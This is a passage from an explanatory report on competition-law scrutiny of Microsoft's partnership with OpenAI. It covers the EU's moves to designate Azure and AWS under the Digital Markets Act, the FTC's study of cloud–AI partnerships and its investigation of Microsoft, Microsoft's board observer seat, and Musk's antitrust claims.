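AI is not on the DMA's list of regulated services, but Vestager argued in her 2024 speech that the law covers AI built into a service that the Commission has designated, such as an operating system. On that reading, the law already covered AI features in Windows but not OpenAI's models on Azure, because the Commission had not designated Azure.

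On 18 November 2025, the European Commission began to consider whether to designate Azure and AWS as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). In *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025), it announced an investigation into each service and a third into whether the DMA's existing duties suit cloud computing.

On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft of its preliminary view that their cloud services should be designated under the DMA. Neither service meets the DMA's usual numerical thresholds, so the Commission relied on other evidence, which it summarised in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). It cited evidence that customers find it expensive to switch and that both providers have held leading positions for many years. It also thought that their AI tools and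 partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement".

The remark did not name OpenAI, but it bears on the foreclosure concern. If the Commission is right, AI now matters more to customers' choice of cloud than the CMA had found by January 2025, and exclusive access to an important model could harm rival clouds more. By June 2026, though, OpenAI had gained the right to sell through those rivals.

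Designation would give Microsoft six months to comply. *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules* (Foo) reported that the duties would limit how far Microsoft could favour its own services and require it to make Azure work with other services and let customers move their data. Fines for breaking the DMA can reach 10% of worldwide sales, or 20% for repeated breaches. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported AWS's objection that the EU's Data Act already covers cloud services and that more rules could deter investment.

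None of these duties would undo Microsoft's stake in OpenAI or its licence. They could still matter to a business that uses GPT models on Azure, because they would make it easier to move its data to another provider. It is less clear whether the limits on favouring Microsoft's own services would cover OpenAI's models, which Microsoft sells but does not own.

Stan, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that the final decision was expected in November 2026 but could be delayed, which it was. On 6 December, Pritchard (2026) wrote in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* that two unnamed sources had told Reuters to expect both designations, but that the Commission had not yet announced them.

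## The US investigation and the board observer seat

Under US law, the agencies could challenge Microsoft's investment in OpenAI without proving control, the issue on which the UK and EU merger reviews ended. They would have to show likely harm to competition or a breach of a specific rule, such as the one on shared directors. The FTC has studied the partnership and is investigating Microsoft more broadly, but it does not appear to have formally accused either company of breaking antitrust law through their deal.

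### What the agencies could use

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits a company from buying all or part of another if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. In 1957 the Supreme Court applied it to the chemicals company du Pont, which owned 23% of General Motors and sold it paint and fabrics. Du Pont had bought the shares about 30 years before the government sued. The Court held that the government could act whenever the shareholding threatened competition, so the delay that put Microsoft's 2019 investment beyond the CMA's reach would not have stopped an American case. Section 7 exempts shares bought solely as an investment, but Microsoft's compute contracts and technology licence would make that exemption hard to claim.

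Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include an exclusive compute contract. Section 2 prohibits monopolisation. Section 5 of the FTC Act also covers conduct that is "close to a violation" of the other antitrust laws.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act restricts interlocking directorates, in which one person or company sits on the boards of two competitors. The agencies can enforce it without proving that the shared director harmed competition.

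### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent, to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without investigating a particular breach of the law. The companies supplied material until September, and the agency's technology staff published their findings in January 2025 in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

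The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in their partners' ownership and revenue. To varying degrees, they had also obtained consultation rights and exclusive or preferential treatment. The AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". One cloud company said that this limited its risk, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

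Some terms went well beyond ordinary investment. At least one developer had to offer the same models on its partner's cloud as it sold directly, so it could not release a new model through its own API first. One cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

The FTC staff identified three risks to watch:

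- Cloud companies might hold back compute from developers other than their partners, and the partnerships might concentrate scarce engineering talent in a few firms.
- Spending commitments, exclusivity and technical barriers could make it hard for a developer to change clouds. OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still moving to Azure in December 2020, 17 months after agreeing to do so.
- Cloud companies could use confidential information from their partners to build competing products.

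The evidence for the first risk was weak. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. But chips were scarce everywhere that year, and the document does not show that the company turned start-ups away to favour its partner. The evidence for the third risk was stronger, since the staff had seen the information being shared and all three cloud companies were developing their own models.

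The study gives an unusually close view of how these partnerships work, but it would be hard to build a case against Microsoft from the published version. The staff anonymized most of the internal documents, so readers usually cannot tell whether a passage concerns Microsoft, Amazon or Google. They also gathered no information from other companies in the market and said they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law. The commissioners voted 5–0 to let the staff publish, though according to the FTC's announcement the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part.

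### The agencies divide the work

The FTC and the Justice Department both enforce the antitrust laws, so they agree which of them will handle a particular company. In June 2024 news organisations reported, citing unnamed sources, that the FTC would take the lead on Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Justice Department would take the lead on the chip designer Nvidia. The reported agreement cleared the way for investigations but involved no finding about any of the three companies.

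### The investigation of Microsoft

The FTC's investigation covers much more than OpenAI. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, opened it near the end of the Biden administration, and her successor, Ferguson, has continued it. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) describes it as an inquiry into whether Microsoft illegally monopolises parts of the market for business computing. It is separate from the FTC's 2026 consumer-protection investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, reported in Deutscher's *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (2026).

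In late 2024 the FTC sent Microsoft a compulsory demand for information going back as far as 2016. Most of the questions concerned software licensing, and about a third concerned AI. The agency asked about Microsoft's spending on training models and obtaining data, and its difficulty finding enough computing power for its customers.

According to Bloomberg, the AI questions reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI. If Microsoft would otherwise have built a serious rival to OpenAI's models, the investment removed a competitor before it reached the market. The FTC staff's study offers some support for this concern. Executives at one unnamed cloud company agreed in a meeting that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI made no sense when it had already invested in a partner. The staff also quoted a cloud company that saw its partnership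 as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, which counts against the concern.

To prove harm, the FTC would need to know what Microsoft cancelled, why, and how good the product might have been. Companies often drop weak projects, and Microsoft kept developing its smaller Phi models. It would also matter whether Microsoft stopped by choice or because the contract required it. The FTC could examine the contract's former ban on using OpenAI's research to build a rival AGI as an agreement under the Sherman Act. If Microsoft chose to stop to save money, that decision would fit better under section 7 of the Clayton Act, as an effect of the investment.

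Microsoft is also suspected of structuring its AI deals to avoid review. Companies must notify the US agencies of many large acquisitions before completing them. However, a company buying an interest in a limited liability company generally has to notify them only if it becomes entitled to at least half of the profits, or half of the assets if the company is wound up. Microsoft invested in one such company, OpenAI Global, LLC. Microsoft and OpenAI have not published the full terms of Microsoft's profit share, so outsiders cannot easily check how the rule applied.

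The FTC staff thought that "increased merger scrutiny" was one reason partnerships and similar deals had become more common. In June 2024, the press reported an FTC inquiry into whether Microsoft had avoided merger notification, but it concerned Microsoft's hiring of staff from Inflection, not its investment in OpenAI. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business and had not put it up for sale, which gave Microsoft an ordinary reason to invest in the business rather than buy it. Even if Microsoft had deliberately avoided notification, section 7 would still have applied to the investment, because it also covers deals that companies do not have to notify.

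The Information reported that FTC officials asked rivals about Microsoft's exclusive right to run OpenAI's models on its cloud and its share of OpenAI's revenue. They also asked how Microsoft sold Copilot and resold OpenAI's models to developers. Microsoft has since given up that exclusivity, so these questions now matter more for judging past conduct than for deciding what to change.

By February 2026 the FTC had sent civil investigative demands, compulsory requests similar to subpoenas, to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the FTC was looking for evidence that Microsoft made Windows and Office harder to use on rival clouds. The agency also asked about Microsoft's bundling of AI and security software into those products. None of the questions the sources described concerned Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which weakly suggests that the partnership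 had become a smaller part of the case.

Bloomberg reported at the time that the FTC had made no final decision. The FTC does not appear to have filed a complaint, reached a settlement or announced that it had closed the investigation by early December 2026, so the investigation is probably still open. The FTC does not have to publish anything while it investigates, and it can end an inquiry without bringing a case.

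### Eight months on OpenAI's board

Microsoft obtained its observer seat on OpenAI's board after the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023. The dismissal had surprised Microsoft, and the seat made another such surprise less likely. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice-president responsible for partnerships, became the observer.

A board observer cannot vote, but attends meetings, sees board papers and can still have influence. In a 2020 case about the tobacco company Altria and the e-cigarette maker Juul, two FTC commissioners pointed out that observers often join confidential discussions of strategy and can argue for the outcome they want. *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws’ Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates* (2025), a memo by the law firm Cadwalader, quotes them as saying, "While they don't have a vote, they certainly have a say." How much Templeton said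 at OpenAI's meetings is not public.

Microsoft gave up the seat with immediate effect in a letter to OpenAI dated 9 July 2024. It wrote that the seat had given it insight into the board's work without compromising the board's independence. Microsoft said that the new board had made good progress and that its own limited role as an observer was no longer necessary.

Many journalists thought regulators were the real reason. Reuters, in a headline that the FTC staff cite in their study, said that Microsoft had left "to stave off antitrust scrutiny". The timing supports this. Eleven days earlier, Margrethe Vestager had named the observer seat as one of the reasons for the European Commission's review. The CMA's inquiry was still open, and the FTC had asked specifically about board seats in its January orders. Three weeks after the letter, Microsoft added OpenAI to the list of competitors in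 its annual report, and a shared board member is a problem under section 8 when the two companies compete.

Microsoft's explanation also has some merit. It had taken the seat during a crisis that was over by July. The FTC staff noted that Microsoft would continue to receive information without the seat from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its stakeholders. Leaving could also no longer help in the EU merger review, because the Commission had already concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

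These explanations are compatible. If the seat had become less useful, even a modest legal risk was a good reason to give it up. That seems the most likely explanation, although no public document shows how Microsoft reached its decision.

### Musk's claim about shared directors

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competing AI business, brought the observer seat before an American court. His amended lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft and others contained 26 claims, several under antitrust law. One claim concerned Templeton, and another concerned the investor Reid Hoffman, who had been a full director of both companies at the same time, from March 2017 to March 2023 according to Musk's lawyers.

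In November 2024 Musk asked the court for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, to prohibit further interlocks and stop the defendants from benefiting from sensitive information they had obtained through the earlier ones. The defendants, who included OpenAI, argued that the claim was moot, meaning there was no live dispute left to resolve, because neither Hoffman nor Templeton was "currently affiliated with OpenAI's board in any capacity".

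The DOJ and FTC disagreed with that reasoning in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), filed on 10 January. They argued that a resignation does not by itself end a section 8 claim, because the defendant could do the same thing again. They relied on *TRW v. FTC*, a 1981 ruling by the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the judge in Musk's case. The director in *TRW* had resigned and given sworn assurances about his future conduct, but the court still refused to treat the case as moot.

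They added that harm can outlast the interlock, because a company that learned a competitor's secrets in the boardroom may keep using them for as long as they remain sensitive. This part of the argument is sound in principle but would be difficult to apply to Microsoft, which also received information from OpenAI as an investor and business partner. Musk would have to show that harmful information came specifically through the board seat. Plans that OpenAI's board discussed in early 2024 may also have lost most of their value by now.

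The agencies wrote that a board observer may be a director under section 8 "in certain circumstances", for example when a company uses one to evade the law and get into meetings it would otherwise be barred from. The title of Cadwalader's memo is broader than that statement. The filing was only advice to the court, and the agencies took no position on whether Microsoft or OpenAI had broken the law.

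Cadwalader expected the policy to survive the change of administration because the FTC's commissioners had backed the filing unanimously. Ferguson and Holyoak supported it in a separate concurring statement, shortly before Ferguson became chair.

Microsoft might have been exempt from Section 8 in any case, because the law does not apply if either company's sales in competition with the other are less than 2% of its total sales. Microsoft's sales in the year to June 2023, the last full financial year before Templeton took the seat, were about $212 billion, which puts the limit at roughly $4.2 billion. ChatGPT was then less than a year old, and Microsoft had only begun to sell comparable products. Whether Microsoft exceeded the limit would depend on how much of its search, cloud and office software business a court counted as competing with OpenAI.

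Winning the point would also have changed little in practice, because the remedy for a breach of section 8 is normally to end the interlock, as Microsoft had already done. According to Cadwalader, the greater risk is that an interlock can help prove an unlawful agreement under the Sherman Act, for which a private plaintiff may recover substantial damages.

Musk also alleged that OpenAI's investors had agreed not to fund its rivals, which he called a group boycott. The DOJ and FTC explained the law in terms that could help him, writing that a boycott can be illegal even if the target finds money elsewhere and the participants made no formal agreement. Again, they did not say whether the allegation was true.

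### The antitrust claims after the 2026 trial

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the preliminary injunction in March 2025, which left the antitrust claims undecided. The trial in spring 2026 dealt with other claims. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Fortune, 2026). She also dismissed his claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict did not resolve the questions about the observer seat, the alleged boycott or the partnership's effect on competition.

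The trial may still have damaged Musk's antitrust case. Witnesses spoke at length about how fiercely AI companies compete, and the judge said afterwards that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". Swift (2026) concluded in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* that the testimony would not make those claims easier to prove. The testimony would be less of an obstacle to the section 8 claim, which does not require proof of harm. Evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI compete with each other would help Musk on that claim.

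In July Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, doubted that the claims would get far, given the judge's scepticism and Microsoft's defence at trial. The court does not appear to have ruled on them by early December 2026.

A separate lawsuit by ChatGPT users deals more directly with the compute contract. The users claim that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.
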